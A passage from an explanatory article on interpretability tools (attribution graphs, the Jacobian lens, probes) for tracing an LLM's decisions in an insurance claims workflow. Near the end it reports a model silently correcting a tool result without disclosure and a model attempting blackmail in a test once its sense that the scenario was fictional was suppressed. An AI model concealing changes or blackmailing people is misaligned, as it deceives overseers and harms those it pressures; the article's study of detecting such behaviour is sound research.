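4. Prune the graph. Keeping the most influential parts typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and costs 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so people label them and group similar ones by hand.
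5. Check the graph by intervention. Suppress a group of features in the original model and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

In one example, the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", with 65% probability. The graph has two main paths. The words "plays" and "sport" raise the probability of sports in general, while the name raises the probability of basketball and lowers that of football. Suppressing the features behind either path had a large effect on the output and a smaller effect on the other path. This is close to a contrastive explanation, because the first path favours both sports and only the second explains why the model wrote "basketball" rather than "football".

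Much remains unexplained. Without error terms, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. Adding the error terms restores the match for a given prompt, but they have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show where their contribution came from. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be combined into one figure for the unexplained share.

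The frozen attention patterns are perhaps the more serious gap when explaining decisions. A graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to that token. If the outcome call refused the kitchen claim because it attended to the claims history instead of the failed hose joint, the graph would leave out that step. The interventions Ameisen and colleagues used to check their graphs also held attention fixed. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces a method that looks for the signals that make the model attend from one token to another, and it needs no replacement model.

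Several organisations have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, which hosts tools for this research. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces *circuit-tracer*, a free library for open-weight models, and describes the graphs as only "partially" revealing a model's steps. The library requires a trained replacement for the model being studied. An insurer whose model has no such replacement would have to train one, at considerable cost.

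### Reading words that the model hasn't written

The Jacobian lens, a more recent method, produces a list of words instead of a graph. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change in a layer's activations affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and converting the result into token scores as usual ranks the words that those activations generally make the model more likely to say, now or later.

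One of their demonstrations closely resembles a decision point. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the last result had made it either happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch, then reply with a single letter. At the end of the prompt, before any reply, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these representations, the choice flipped in both directions. This showed that the model used the strategy they had read, though they tested only a single pair of prompts.

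A broader test used 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. One asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, where the unstated step is "spider". Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer for 70% of the questions on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The lens can also show a word that has no effect on the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model name French, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. An engineer who finds "history" in the lens during the outcome call therefore has to intervene to learn whether the word influenced the refusal.

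The lens may show auditors something missing from the trace. In one test, Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's incorrect result with the correct value and didn't disclose the change. The lens showed "secret" immediately after the wrong result appeared. It had already shown "hiding" before the result came back, but the researchers attribute that to instructions that described tool calls as private, so "hiding" alone was not evidence of a plan.

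In a blackmail scenario, the unmodified Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed nobody in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The model's recognition that the scenario was artificial had therefore contributed to its good behaviour. Changing the prompt could hardly have isolated that influence as cleanly.

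The words the lens can pick out at any one time account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and much routine processing doesn't depend on them. If refusing claims with old leaks had become routine for a model, the lens might show nothing unusual. It also lists only single tokens without showing how they relate, so "staining", "history" and "refuse" could appear together with no indication of which led to the refusal. At some points the listed words make no sense. In the last few layers the lens mostly shows the next token, so the engineer has to read earlier layers to avoid the mistake Han and colleagues describe.

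### From one token to a whole run

All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which hosted services generally don't give their customers. An open model run on the same claims may reach the same refusal through a different internal process, so it is no substitute for the hosted model.

Even with access to the weights, the methods mostly explain one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token. If each of the three model calls in the claims workflow generates 400 tokens, one run contains 1,200 passes. An attribution graph for the word "refuse" would probably lead back largely to the sentences about staining, because the model had just generated them and they were now part of its input. Explaining those sentences would take another graph for each token.

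The graphs also stop wherever ordinary code runs, such as the clause lookup between the type call and the outcome call, so the engineer would have to join them using the provenance links in the decision record. She can save work by first resampling the reasoning to find the sentence that matters most (in the invented refusal, the one about checking clause 4.2) and then examining only the passes that produced it.

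Probes require much less computation to use across a workflow, since each needs only one vector per decision. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a probe while the model runs to predict whether a question needs a tool, and the program then starts the model's reply with a sentence announcing that choice. An insurer could use a probe more cautiously, by sending a claim to a person whenever the probe's early prediction and the final branch disagree. It would have to refit and retest the probe whenever the model changed.

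None of these methods can explain the random draw. For the bicycle claim, a graph might show why the model was more likely to dismiss the one-day difference as a slip than to treat it as a conflict, but not why it produced the less likely reading in a particular run.
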